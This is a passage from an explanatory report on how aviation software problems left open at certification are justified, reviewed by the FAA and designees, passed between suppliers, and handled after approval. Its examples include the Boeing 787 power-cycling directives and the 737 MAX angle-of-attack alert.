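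Once engineers know the trigger, they can also reproduce it in tests far more often than it occurs in service. If the callout works correctly through 3,000 simulated transfers, the formula above, with transfers in place of hours, gives 95% confidence that the callout fails in at most about one transfer in 1,000. At one transfer every ten seconds, the test takes a little over eight hours. The simulated transfers have to resemble real ones, including whatever else happens on the aircraft at the time.

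Butler and Finelli acknowledge this exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, demonstrating the same failure rate takes about 16 days for a system that receives one input a month and over a million years for one that receives ten a second. They doubt that the exception helps much in practice, because flight controls need at least ten inputs a second and slower systems usually take longer to process each one.

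### Problems that are harmless only separately

Suppose another team at the invented manufacturer has an open problem in which the warning computer skips a spoken callout if another warning is sounding. The team classes this as Functional with a Minor effect, because the pilot can still read the height from the display.

A generator failure causes a power transfer and sounds a warning, so one event can freeze the left altitude and silence the callout. The rig tests missed this because the engineers transferred the power with a switch, which sounded no warning. Each report's justification relied on the part that the other report describes as faulty. With only the other display left as protection, the effect is Major again. The manufacturer can correct one of the faults, or class both as Significant and rely on the rarity of the trigger, which does not depend on the callout.

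An applicant with 40 open problems has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs to consider. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 130 hours, and there are also 9,880 groups of three. A more practical method is to record the function each problem affects, the event that triggers it and the mitigations it relies on. Engineers can then examine the problems that share an entry, and check whether any open problem affects something that another report uses as a mitigation. A search by function alone might miss the pair in the example, since one fault is in a display and the other in a warning computer.

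Even problems that never interact can add up. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault may be negligible, but a program with 1,000 of them would produce an error about every five years.

A related mistake is to multiply small probabilities without showing that the events are independent. If a fault and the failure of its software monitor each occur once in 100,000 hours, an applicant might claim that they coincide once in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so programmers working separately tend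 to go wrong in the same places.

Testing is unlikely to expose the mistake. Butler and Finelli calculate that if joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times the claimed rate, a 100-year test would most likely record none. Separate power and separate data protect the callout from some shared causes of failure, but not from a misunderstanding shared by the people who wrote the requirements.

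The spaceflight practice *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* deals with some of these difficulties by giving each problem two ratings, one for the consequences if it had happened in flight and one for the cause and corrective action. Reviewers can therefore still see how serious a problem was even if the fix is good, whereas the aviation classes already take mitigations into account. Reviewers must also evaluate all the "Red Flag" reports as a set, and the reviews before shipping and launch cover the risk these reports add.

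### What the argument rests on

Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of the argument in DO-178C also provides terms for checking a justification. In their terms, an argument has a conclusion, premises that support it, and a warrant, which is the reason the premises are enough. It may also have assumptions, which it relies on without arguing for them. In the display example, the conclusion is that the remaining effect is Minor. The premises are that the callout comes at the right height and that the other display stays correct. The warrant is that a crew with the callout and a correct display will not be misled by one display that is four seconds behind. The simulator trials were meant to test this warrant, which an engineer could easily leave unwritten.

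The frozen altitude rules out DO-178C's argument from correctness, because the code does not meet a requirement to remove old data. The manufacturer therefore has to argue from the design of the aircraft and the behaviour of the crew that the problem may stay open.

If nobody had written a requirement to remove old data, the code would meet its requirements and pass every test based on them. The display would still freeze, but the software team could truthfully report no deviation.

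Process problems damage the confidence argument, which Holloway and Graydon separate from the main argument about the software itself. The confidence argument addresses whether there is good reason to trust the main one. Skipping an independent review, for example, changes no statement about the code but removes a reason to believe those statements. This matters especially at Level A, because Holloway and Graydon found that everything Level A adds to Level B concerns confidence.

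The applicant then has to explain how much the lost confidence matters, often without a written rationale for the objective that was missed. Holloway and Graydon suggest that these missing rationales may partly explain why applicants report different treatment from different assessors.

The argument also depends on the quality of the project's documents. DO-178C expects them to be complete and consistent, but Holloway and Graydon found no specific objective that requires a developer to show that the software requirements are complete. A justification for an open problem has the same weakness. In the example, one incorrect wiring drawing would invalidate the conclusion even if everything from the circuit to the simulator trials were right.

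Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating practices that avoid and remove bugs as evidence that a program may have no faults at all, rather than as evidence that it fails at some particular low rate. Once the team has found a fault and decided to keep it, the program can't be fault-free. Evidence from the development process doesn't show how often that fault will cause trouble, so the applicant needs evidence about the fault itself.

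Such evidence applies to only one installation. Holloway and Graydon could not judge many of the supporting arguments in DO-178C without the details of an actual project, and they suggest the FAA may be wise to approve software only for specific products. The hypothetical manufacturer would have to recheck the wiring, the callout and the crew procedures before reusing its justification on another aircraft.

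## How regulators and their designees examine the justifications

Once an applicant has explained why each problem may stay open, someone else must judge the explanation. In the United States, that person may be an FAA engineer or a designee, and neither is likely to read every report. Between 2010 and 2018, the FAA gave its engineers specific instructions about open problems, and an engineer could refuse to let a problem stay open if they thought safety might suffer. The FAA later dropped those instructions, and its 2022 guidance mainly covers what applicants should do.

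### The four stages of involvement

The review starts long before the software is ready. In Order 8110.49 Change 1, its 2011 instructions to certification staff, the FAA described four reviews, known as stages of involvement:

1. The planning review takes place once the developer has completed most of its plans and standards. Reviewers check whether following them would satisfy DO-178B, the version of the standard then in use. They also look at the safety assessment and the software levels.
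2. The development review takes place when at least half of the requirements, design and code are ready. Reviewers check whether the developers are following the plans.
3. The verification review takes place when at least half of the verification and test data are ready. Reviewers look at how thoroughly the tests cover the requirements and the code.
4. The final review takes place when the developer has built and verified the version that it wants to install on aircraft.

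Some projects combined reviews, and others needed more than four. The developer had to make its problem reports available at every review after the first, so a reviewer who attended them all could see the reports accumulate.

At the final review, reviewers have the Software Accomplishment Summary with its list of open problems, the problem reports, the test results, the quality assurance records and an index that identifies the exact version of the software. The FAA wanted all software-related problem reports "addressed" before approval, but an addressed report could still be open, since the accomplishment summary had to cover unresolved problems.

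If reviewers reject a weak justification at the final review, the developer has to change a finished program. Reviewers can prevent some of these disputes by examining, at the planning review, the developer's scheme for classifying problems, before anyone has a particular problem to defend.

The FAA wanted each review team to include someone who knew software engineering and someone familiar with the system safety assessment. Without the second person, a team would struggle to tell whether a problem classified as Minor could have a Major effect. After the review, the team divided its results into findings, which were failures to show compliance with a DO-178B objective, and observations, which were possible improvements that the applicant did not have to act on before approval. A reviewer who thought a justification was weak therefore had to connect the weakness to an objective or use the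 separate power to refuse a deferral.

In 2017, the FAA deleted its descriptions of the four reviews "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews". Its 2018 order refers to the scope and number of reviews, "if any". Engineers still commonly use the names of the four reviews.

### How closely the FAA looks

How closely regulators examine the justifications depends first on the software level. The FAA's 2011 order called for low FAA involvement for Level D software, low or medium for Level C, and medium or high for Levels A and B. To settle uncertain cases, an engineer could score the project on 25 criteria in five groups: certification experience, development capability, service history, the system, and the designees. A higher score, up to a maximum of 212 points, meant less FAA involvement.

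| Total score | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | High | High | Medium | Low |
| 80 to 130 | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Above 130 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

A project that raised a new policy question, for example by using an unusual design method, typically received high involvement at Levels A and B and at least medium at Levels C and D.

The criteria about designees carried more weight than any other group, with up to 55 points. A developer of Level C software might score 100 with a designee who is overworked, has little experience of DO-178B or other software standards, and has never dealt with a similar system. Replacing this designee with an available specialist could add 35 points and reduce the FAA's involvement from medium to low, although the software and its open problems would be the same. This is reasonable if the new designee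 examines the work as critically as the FAA would. But the scale for a designee's "authority, autonomy, and independence" ran from "None" through "Self-starter" to "Outgoing", which describes temperament as much as willingness to disagree with an employer.

The FAA removed this chapter in 2017 to fit its wider policy on risk, but kept the scoring worksheets. In 2018, it listed the factors that determine how many reviews a project needs, including the software level, the size and novelty of the system, and the experience of the applicant and its designees. The list does not include the number and seriousness of open problems. These would be hard to include because the FAA wants to settle its involvement as early as possible, when few problems are known. An applicant with a good record may therefore reach the end of a project with a worrying list of open problems and only a light review planned,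 though the FAA can still decide to look more closely.

### What a sample can miss

Reviewers examine a sample of the project's data and use it to judge the rest. They might trace a few requirements through the design and code to the test results, or check some of the configuration management records.

This works better for finding a flawed process than for finding a few bad decisions. Suppose an applicant has 300 open reports, and a reviewer chooses 30 at random and reads them carefully. If the company has misunderstood the classes and put 30 of the 300 reports in too low a class, the reviewer has about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. If only three reports are in the wrong class, the probability of missing all three is:

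(270 / 300) × (269 / 299) × (268 / 298) ≈ 0.73

To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the three, the reviewer would need to read 189 reports.

Reviewers can improve these odds by reading every Significant report and concentrating on the functions where a mistake would be most dangerous. It also makes sense to sample the lower classes, because a reviewer who searches by class will miss a dangerous problem that the company has filed under Life-cycle data.

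### Designees and the 2020 law

The FAA can delegate both on-site reviews and desk reviews, and wrote in 2011 that it did so "in many cases". A designee with the right authority could also approve the version of the software used in official tests. The FAA conducted its own reviews partly to monitor designees.

A designee who works at the company may follow the project every day, know which teams write careful reports, and hear about a problem long before the final review. But the designee may also have to tell their employer that a justification is inadequate and that the delivery will be late. The FAA took some account of this by making management's support for designees one of its scoring criteria.

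Congress tightened the rules on delegation after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the FAA must approve each person a manufacturer selects to act for the agency within the manufacturer's own designee organisation. Except for routine tasks, the FAA also may not delegate findings of compliance for any large-aeroplane feature whose failure could have Hazardous or Catastrophic effects until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human factors.

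This second rule matters for open problems because many justifications depend on what pilots will do. In the invented frozen-altitude example, the manufacturer assumed that crews would act on a spoken callout and check the other display. If the same failure on both displays could be Hazardous, the FAA would probably have to examine these assumptions itself before leaving the rest to a designee.

In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. These certificates cover individual aircraft as they leave the factory, so the change does not affect who judges the design or its open problems.

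### What Chapter 14 told FAA engineers to do

Chapter 14 of the 2011 order dealt with problem reporting on projects with several layers of suppliers. The FAA was concerned that suppliers might not know what a fault would do to the aircraft, and that applicants might not see what their suppliers were recording. It told its project engineers to:

- review, as appropriate, any problem that the applicant proposed to leave open after certification, and bring in flight test or systems specialists if necessary;
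- ensure that the applicant had considered how open problems related to one another, and whether any had become more critical in combination;
- ensure that the applicant had reassessed the open reports on any previously developed software for the new aircraft or system;
- ensure that the applicant had reviewed open reports connected with operating limitations, manufacturers' service bulletins or airworthiness directives, which are mandatory corrections;
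- decide whether any open problem called for restrictions before FAA pilots flew the aircraft in tests;
- check that the accomplishment summary listed the unresolved problems and any functional limitations.

An engineer needed only "concerns that safety might be impacted" to refuse to let a specific problem stay open. In the altitude example, an engineer who doubted that the two displays had separate power supplies could have refused the deferral without proving that the wiring drawing was wrong. The manufacturer would then have had to correct the fault or provide better evidence.

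The engineer also had to be satisfied that the applicant's plans defined when a problem could be deferred, and that they involved engineers from flight test, human factors and other disciplines in reviewing how suppliers resolved problems. Each supplier could have only one problem reporting system, so that it could not record problems where the applicant would not see them.

The applicant also had to describe how it would set an "upper boundary or target limit" on the number of problems left open after certification, and how it would set a time limit for resolving them. The FAA did not set either figure. One company could propose a limit of 20 problems and another a limit of 500, and an FAA engineer would have to decide whether each was sensible for the project.

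### Why a long list counts against the software

The FAA wanted a limit because it took a significant number of unresolved reports as a sign that "the software may not be fully mature and its assurance questionable". A long list of open reports can mean that testers are still finding faults faster than programmers can correct them, in which case the program probably contains many others that nobody has found.

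A long list is also harder to examine, as Brazil's regulator, ANAC, pointed out in the consultation on the current guidance. At 15 minutes each, 300 reports would take one reviewer 75 hours, not counting the time needed to compare them.

The number of open reports can mislead, because large programs have more problems and careful testers record more of them. Suppose two projects each have 120 open reports. On the first, nearly all are documentation defects recorded a year ago, and testers now find two new problems a month. On the second, 40 of the reports affect functions of the aircraft, and testers find 30 new problems a month. The second project's software is much less likely to be ready, but a reviewer can see this only if the applicant has sorted the reports and recorded when each one arrived.

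This is why unsorted lists cause so much frustration. Patmos, the consultancy that complained of them, saw the new guidance as a way to give everyone the same expectations about how applicants communicate and assess open problems. Companies complain that explaining hundreds of minor items to outsiders takes a great deal of work. Astronautics asked to group the problems that would be of little interest to anyone further up the supply chain. In EASA's replies to the consultation, the authorities accepted that summaries for the whole aircraft could filter out such items, provided that the detailed lists remained fully visible. They added that neither the number of problems nor the difficulty of describing them was a reason not to report them.

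### From the 2010 notice to the 2022 circulars

The FAA first issued the Chapter 14 instructions in Notice 8110.110, dated 27 January 2010. It moved the notice's four chapters into Order 8110.49 in September 2011. The FAA kept Chapter 14 when it made cuts in April 2017, but in March 2018 it deleted Chapters 5 through 16, including 14. It wanted to eliminate duplication and conflict, and explained that the topics were "now addressed in AC 20-115D, AC 00-69, or were removed". It did not specify which of these applied to problem reporting.

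EASA published AMC 20-189 in July 2020, and the FAA followed with AC 20-189 and its companion, AC 00-71, on 16 September 2022. The FAA therefore had neither Chapter 14 nor its replacement for four and a half years after March 2018. The authorities could still set expectations for individual projects through issue papers in the United States and certification review items in Europe. Thales Avionics, a French equipment maker, welcomed the joint guidance partly because it would replace such documents.

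| Subject | FAA order, Chapter 14 (2011) | AC 20-189 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | FAA engineers and designees | Applicants and developers |
| Scope | Software problems, especially those that suppliers manage | Software, electronic hardware and systems that could contribute to a Major or worse failure condition |
| Classes | The applicant defines categories and says when deferral is acceptable | Four standard classes in order of priority |
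| Decision to leave a problem open | The engineer reviews proposed deferrals and can refuse them | The applicant should resolve a Significant problem if it cannot show that the safety effect is acceptable; the decision "may involve coordination" with the authority |
| Combinations of problems | The engineer checks that the applicant has considered them | The applicant assesses them |
| Technical cause | No specific requirement | The applicant determines it for Significant and Functional problems |
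| Reused software | The engineer checks that the applicant has reassessed its open reports | No specific check, but companies should share reports that may affect their other products |
| Limit on the number left open | The applicant's plans describe how to set one | None |
| Deadline for resolving them | The applicant's plans describe how to set one | None |
| Report to the authority | The engineer checks the list in the accomplishment summary | The applicant provides a summary report "upon request" |

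The change in the last row is smaller than it looks, because applicants who follow DO-178C must still list unresolved problems in the Software Accomplishment Summary. A request matters more for the combined report on a whole system or aircraft, where a reviewer could see how one team's problems affect another's.

EASA and the FAA told Embraer and Pratt & Whitney Canada that a company modifying an existing product could keep its old process instead of adopting the new guidance, if an authority had already accepted that process and it covered open problems. A company that wrote a limit into its plans under the 2011 order may therefore still apply that limit.

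### What happened to the limit and the deadline

AC 20-189 has no limit or deadline, but that alone does not prove that the FAA abandoned them. The FAA could have moved them to another document, and there are three obvious candidates.

AC 00-69, the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), covers the analysis of software changes, the connections between software components, and error handling. It mentions problem reports only in connection with listing those that a planned change will correct. AC 20-115D, in which the FAA accepts DO-178C, keeps part of the old check on open problem reports for reused software.

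The third candidate is AC 00-71, the FAA's *Best Practices for Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022). The FAA describes conformity with this circular as voluntary, so it could recommend a limit but not restore an obligation to have one. EASA's matching guidance material sets no limit or deadline either and only encourages, in general terms, resolving problems early.

The best evidence that the authorities deliberately left out the limit is their reply to ANAC. ANAC had asked for an item on large numbers of open problems, so that its staff could cite it whenever necessary. EASA and the FAA shared ANAC's concern but preferred early management and case-by-case plans to a general rule.

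The authorities also declined to set deadlines for companies to correct the failings in their processes that had allowed problems to arise. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association wanted companies to be able to schedule these corrections for a future update. Another commenter warned that a company with no update planned might never make them. The authorities answered that the timing should depend on the potential effect on safety, and that companies should preferably not wait for the next update.

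The power to refuse approval never depended on Chapter 14 alone. An authority can withhold approval from any applicant that has not shown compliance with the airworthiness regulations, and an unconvincing justification for a dangerous fault is a failure to show compliance. The FAA removed a clear written instruction to use this power on individual open problems when it deleted the chapter. An engineer who wants to refuse approval over such a problem now has to argue from the regulations, or from the passage in AC 20-189 about Significant problems without sufficient mitigation.

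### The case for and against looser rules

A company can easily evade a limit on the number of open problems. If it is close to its limit, it can combine several faults in one report, or describe an unfinished requirement as a product improvement. It might also rush to close 50 spelling mistakes while a difficult fault stays open. Since the FAA never set a number, a company could also propose a limit so high that it would never reach it.

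Requiring a company to fix a harmless problem by a strict deadline could also make the aircraft slightly less safe, because the correction can introduce new faults. Without a deadline, the company can wait until it has other reasons to change the program.

In other ways, the current guidance is stricter than Chapter 14. Companies must sort problems into common classes and confirm any mitigation that another company controls before relying on it. They must also find the technical cause of Significant and Functional problems. The manufacturers' association objected to the last requirement. It argued that finding the cause may take much longer than fixing the fault, and that a company can sometimes devise a sound mitigation without knowing the cause. EASA and the FAA kept the requirement as the general rule but allowed exceptions in individual cases.

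Having nearly the same rules in the US and Europe also helps manufacturers, who can prepare one set of evidence for both authorities. In its comments on EASA's proposal, the FAA expected economic benefits from a simpler certification process and no effect on safety.

The main argument against the looser rules is that they depend on a reviewer who has the time and confidence to intervene. In 2011, an engineer could ask for the applicant's limit and compare the list with it. Today, an engineer with no specific rule to cite has to decide that the list is too long, persuade the applicant, and perhaps negotiate a plan to shorten the list. This is harder if the reviewer is a designee whose employer wants to deliver the aircraft.

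A deferral without a deadline can become permanent, and EASA saw this happen with Life-cycle data problems. More serious faults can also wait a long time. Boeing, for example, decided to leave the 737 MAX angle-of-attack alert uncorrected until a later software update.

Losing the limit on the total number of open problems seems to matter less than losing the deadline. A reviewer who knows the class of each problem and how quickly new ones are appearing has better information than a total could provide, but the current guidance offers no similar substitute for a deadline. A deadline can vary with the seriousness of each problem, and an applicant that misses it has to explain why. The FAA could have asked applicants to propose a date for each Significant and Functional problem without restoring the limit on the total.

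### What outsiders can't check

Applicants treat their accomplishment summaries as proprietary, and AC 20-189 provides for reports to the authority and affected companies, not to the public. There appear to be no published figures on how many problems are open at a typical approval, how they divide among the four classes, or how often the FAA or its designees refuse a deferral. When Astronautics mentioned "potentially hundreds," the company was arguing for less detailed reporting, and it did not say how common such lists were.

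A refusal rate would be hard to interpret even if the FAA published one. Few refusals could mean that reviewers are too lenient, or that applicants fix doubtful problems before a reviewer has to refuse them. Data on how many problems applicants leave open would be more useful, because it would show whether the number rose after the FAA deleted Chapter 14 in 2018.

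## Telling others about open problems and following them after approval

The companies that build the rest of the aircraft need the lists of open problems, which the public doesn't see. A software supplier tells the equipment maker what is wrong, the equipment maker tells the aircraft maker, and the aircraft maker decides what the airline and its pilots have to know. After approval, information also comes back from airlines and further testing, sometimes about faults nobody had recorded.

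### Why a supplier may not know what a fault does

By 2011, many applicants had shifted development, verification and certification work to suppliers who had previously shown compliance only for their own components. The FAA worried that these suppliers lacked the expertise for this broader work and, in particular, might not be able to tell whether a problem in their component would affect the aircraft.

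The FAA also considered each transfer of data between companies a risk, and had already seen trouble with requirements, problem reports and changes when nobody checked the data at that point. It wanted the applicant's plans to describe how suppliers would notify the applicant of any problem that could affect safety, performance, operation or compliance. If the two companies used incompatible databases, the plans had to include a way to verify data translated between them. An applicant could instead give suppliers access to its own database if it limited access to trained people.

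The FAA deleted these instructions in 2018, but the current guidance addresses the same weakness. Under it, every company in the chain should manage its own problem reports and describe any problem it can't resolve in terms that the affected companies understand. The FAA expects the fuller process of classifying, assessing and reporting open problems at least for TSO equipment, each system and the whole product. A company that supplies only software may therefore leave the formal assessment to its customer, so the supplier's description of the fault is especially important.

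### What the summary report contains

The main document companies exchange is the open problem report summary. An applicant can assemble it from its suppliers' summaries and can refer readers to fuller records if those readers have access to them. The left column below follows the FAA's list of contents, and the right column gives a practical use for each entry.

| Entry | What the next company can do with it |
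|---|---|
| Identifying number | Ask the supplier about the problem, and recognise it in later versions |
| Affected part or process | Check whether its own product contains that part |
| Title or summary | Sort a long list and send each problem to the right specialist |
| Description | Work out what the fault would do to its own system or aircraft |
| Conditions under which the problem occurs | Compare them with its own installation, and reproduce the fault in a test |
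| Class | Decide what to examine first, and choose a different class if it has better information |
| Known relationships with other open problems | Look for dangerous combinations |
| Mitigations or justifications, for Significant and Functional problems | Check that each safeguard exists in its own design, and avoid removing it later |
| Functional limitations and operating restrictions, for the same two classes | Write them into installation instructions or flight manuals |
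| Extent or nature of the departure from the process, for Process problems | Judge which evidence it can no longer rely on |
| Reason the error cannot affect safety or function, for problems in the lower classes | Challenge the reason if it conflicts with what the company knows about the aircraft |

The entry on relationships can cover only the problems the supplier knows about. A display maker can report that two of its own faults interact, but it won't know that another company's warning computer has an open problem with its callouts. The first company to receive both reports has to make that connection.

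The list of required contents doesn't include the date of a planned correction, so a recipient can't tell from it whether a problem will last six months or the life of the aircraft. It also doesn't separately cover how severe the effect would be without the mitigation. An aircraft maker planning to change that mitigation would want to know this, and has to work it out from the description or ask.

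### Why the wording has to change along the way

The frozen altitude might need three different descriptions, one for each reader:

- **For the programmer:** The receiver's restart routine gives the stored altitude a new arrival time.
- **For the aircraft maker:** After a power interruption of 20 to 50 milliseconds, the display can show an altitude up to four seconds old, with no warning flag.
- **For the pilot:** After a change of power source, do not rely on the altitude on the affected side for four seconds.

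The programmer's version is accurate, but an aircraft maker could learn almost nothing about the danger from it. The pilot's version leaves out the length of the interruption, which a pilot can't measure. The aircraft maker needs that figure to compare with how long its own electrical system takes to switch supplies. If the supplier had written "brief interruption" to make the report easier to read, the aircraft maker might have concluded that its own interruptions were too short to matter.

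### What an equipment maker may leave out

The maker of TSO equipment can omit Process and Life-cycle data problems that installers don't need for their own approval. An aircraft maker therefore doesn't have to read about spelling mistakes in a supplier's design documents. But some documentation errors matter to installers. If a document gives the wrong software part number, for example, the unit may work perfectly, but the installer can't use the document to confirm that the correct version is loaded.

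The equipment maker decides which open problems installers need to know about, although it may know little about their aircraft. The authority can ask to see every open problem when it considers the TSO authorisation, but the guidance gives installers no similar right.

### How a problem becomes an instruction

Some mitigations work only if the next person in the chain acts, so the aircraft or equipment maker has to turn the entry in the summary report into an instruction.

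A safeguard that depends on how someone installs the equipment belongs in the installation manual. In the display example, the supplier could tell installers to connect the two displays to separate power supplies. A safeguard that depends on avoiding a particular operation becomes a limitation in the flight manual, such as the ban on manual power transfers below 1,000 feet. If pilots have to respond to the fault, they need a procedure.

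One real example of a crew procedure comes from the Boeing 787, although the problem was discovered in service. In moist or icy weather, the aircraft could display a falsely low airspeed before its systems detected the error and alerted the crew. A pilot who believed the display might move the controls abruptly. In 2016, the FAA gave operators 15 days to add a procedure to the flight manual, telling crews to avoid abrupt control inputs after a sudden drop in airspeed and to disconnect the autopilot before flying manually. Operators could comply by inserting a copy of the FAA's order into the manual. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the agency proposed a software update that would end the requirement.

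A procedure like this is quick to introduce, but the fault remains and the protection depends on pilots remembering what to do.

The FAA's guidance lists four levels of company, ending with the maker of the aircraft, engine or propeller. Operators are not on the list, so they depend on the aircraft maker to tell them about any problem that affects them. If the aircraft maker decides that a problem needs no instruction, operators may never hear of it. Airlines were in this position with the 737 MAX angle-of-attack alert, which the next section covers.

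### When someone finds a problem after approval

A company should put any problem it finds after approval through the same process as the earlier ones. The FAA also expects it to correct any wider failing in its methods that the problem reveals, and to tell teams developing other products that may have the same fault.

The law also requires companies to report some problems to the authority. In the United States, section 21.3 of the aviation regulations applies to holders of type certificates and TSO authorisations, among others. The FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* directs them to a list of reportable failures, malfunctions and defects. A company must report within 24 hours of determining that one of these has occurred, according to the text reprinted by ARSA (2023), a trade association for repair stations. It doesn't have to report failures that it determines were caused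 by improper maintenance, or that someone else has already reported to the FAA.

In Europe, point 21.A.3A requires a company to report anything that has resulted, or may result, in an unsafe condition. EASA allows up to 72 hours after the company identifies the possible danger, but wants to hear about the most serious hazards immediately. The company should then send its first findings and proposed measures within 30 days. EASA encourages a complete analysis within three months, but warns that a rushed analysis may miss the cause and harm safety.

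Both deadlines start when the company recognises what it has found. A company that takes six months to decide whether a fault is reportable can still meet the deadline, so how soon a fault is reported depends heavily on how promptly the company investigates.

EASA therefore also regulates how companies look for problems. They must collect reports of errors, near misses and hazards as well as failures, and they should compare what happens in service with the assumptions behind the approval. This comparison is especially important for problems the applicant has left open. The invented aircraft maker assumed one power interruption per 1,000 flight hours. If airlines report one per 100 hours, the rate of dangerous freezes rises tenfold, to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high for a Major failure condition. The reason for leaving the fault in the software is then no longer valid, even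 though the software hasn't changed since approval.

### When the authority orders a correction

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition, and nobody may operate an affected aircraft without complying with it. EASA must issue one when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft and the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type. Software errors usually meet the second requirement because every copy of the program contains them.

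A problem generally has to be more serious to count as an unsafe condition than to count as Significant. EASA's definition of an unsafe condition covers roughly the effects graded Catastrophic and Hazardous, unless their probability is within the allowed limit. A problem with a Major effect is Significant before approval, but after approval EASA may order a correction only if the problem occurs much too often or the aircraft fails to meet the certification requirements. An authority with doubts about such a problem will usually find it easier to insist on a correction before approval.

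A directive has one feature that the summary report lacks, which is a deadline. EASA also offers a way of judging how long a correction can take. For large aeroplanes, it uses an average risk of one catastrophe from technical causes in 10 million flight hours. If a defect made an aircraft ten times as dangerous for 10% of its life, the average risk over its whole life would nearly double:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

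EASA suggests that a rise of about one third might be acceptable instead. Let *k* be the factor by which a defect multiplies the risk, and *f* the fraction of the aircraft's life for which the defect remains. The limit is then:

f × (k − 1) = 1/3

For a tenfold increase, *f* is 1/27, or about 13 months of a 30-year life, and for a hundredfold increase it is 1/297, or about 37 days. These are upper limits, because other defects will use part of the same allowance over the life of the aircraft. EASA also considers the harm to the public from grounding aircraft, but doesn't accept savings as a reason to exceed the acceptable risk for long.

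### The Boeing 787 generator counter

In April 2015, Boeing told the FAA about a fault it had found in laboratory tests of the 787's generator control units, the computers that manage the aircraft's electrical generators. After 248 days of continuous power, a software counter in each unit passed the largest number it could hold, and the unit went into a failsafe mode.

The FAA's directive, published in the Federal Register (2015), does not give the size of the counter, but the figure fits a common design. A signed 32-bit counter overflows when it reaches 2³¹. If it counts hundredths of a second:

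2³¹ / 100 = 21,474,836 seconds ≈ 248.55 days

A failsafe mode can be a sensible response when one unit fails and the others keep working. But the 787's four main units for its engine-driven generators all contained the same counter, so if they were switched on together, they would all shut down together after 248 days. The aircraft would then lose all its alternating current despite having four units, whatever the phase of flight, and the FAA warned that the crew could lose control of it.

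The mitigation was to switch the power off and on again, which restarted the count. Boeing sent operators instructions on 19 April. The FAA signed the directive on 23 April, requiring operators to switch off the power at least every 120 days, and it took effect on 1 May. The agency skipped the usual public consultation because it considered the danger too urgent. An aircraft already past the 120-day limit had seven days to comply, unless it was less than 120 days old. The work took about an hour and cost an estimated $85 per aircraft, for 28 aircraft registered in the United States.

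The interval left a generous margin, since an operator who missed one power-down and carried out the next on time would reach only 240 days, eight days short of the overflow. The immediate danger also seems to have been small. Boeing's records showed that every 787 in service had already been powered off and on during maintenance, according to Avionics Today's *Boeing 787 Power Issue to Receive Software Fix* (2015).

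The permanent fix took much longer. Boeing issued its first instructions for installing new software in December 2015. The FAA proposed requiring the update in August 2017 and did so in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), which took effect that November. Operators then had 12 months to update all six generator control units on each aircraft, after which they could stop the regular power-downs. That deadline fell about four and a half years after the first directive.

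The work involved may explain part of the delay. Installing the new generator software took an estimated five hours per aircraft, but operators also needed compatible versions of other software, which could add up to 16 hours. In the meantime, the aircraft flew with a potentially catastrophic fault and relied on a simple maintenance task for protection.

This case shows how Boeing and the FAA managed a known fault after the 787 was approved and in service. It is not evidence that anyone had recorded the fault before approval and wrongly left it open. The same is true of the later power-cycling cases below.

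### Later power-cycling directives

| Aircraft and first directive | Fault after continuous power | Possible effect | Required power cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787, 2015 | 248 days | Loss of all alternating current | At least every 120 days |
| Boeing 787, 2016 | 22 days | All three flight control modules reset at once | At least every 21 days |
| Airbus A350, 2017 | 149 hours | Partial or total loss of some avionics functions | At least every 149 hours |
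| Boeing 787, 2020 | 51 days | Misleading flight data on both pilots' displays | At intervals set in Boeing's instructions |

The FAA's 2016 directive on the 787 left a margin of one day between the required interval and the expected fault. Boeing later developed new flight control software and recommended that airlines install it within 12 months. The FAA judged this too slow, and its 2020 proposal allowed six months.

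The A350 problem emerged in service, when operators reported that some avionics had lost communication with the aircraft's network. EASA's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2017) required the regular power cycles, and a 2019 revision let operators end them by installing new software. The update was optional for aircraft already in service, so an airline could legally leave the fault in place and keep switching the power off about every six days. EASA also issued a directive for the A380 after analysis of the same kind of failure, which shows why companies need to check whether a problem in one product also affects their others.

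The 787's 51-day fault resembles the invented example of a frozen altitude, but is more serious. The aircraft could lose the function that detects old data, and if a network switch also failed, both pilots might see wrong altitude, airspeed or attitude without warning. The FAA's 2020 directive on this fault covered 196 aircraft registered in the United States.

The agency's alert to other countries, the *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020), gave the time limit as "51 days (1,000 hours)", but 51 days is 1,224 hours. An operator who used the figure in hours would switch the power off in less than 42 days, which is safe. If the figure in hours had been too high instead, an operator could have followed the notice and still reached the fault.

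## The 737 MAX angle-of-attack alert: a known fault judged acceptable

In August 2017, Boeing found that a standard cockpit alert did not work on most of its new 737 MAX airliners. It recorded the fault, decided it did not affect safety, and postponed the fix until 2020. An FAA designee agreed. Boeing did not tell the airlines or the FAA's own staff until after one of the aircraft crashed in October 2018, following a sensor failure of the kind the alert was meant to reveal. The fullest account of these decisions is in chapter 6 of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote largely from company records.

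### How a fix disabled the alert

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two sensors, one on each side of the forward fuselage. If their readings differ by at least 10 degrees for ten seconds in flight, the message "AOA DISAGREE" should appear on both pilots' displays. Boeing introduced this alert on the previous generation, the 737 NG, in 2006 after a customer asked for it, and made it standard on the MAX too.

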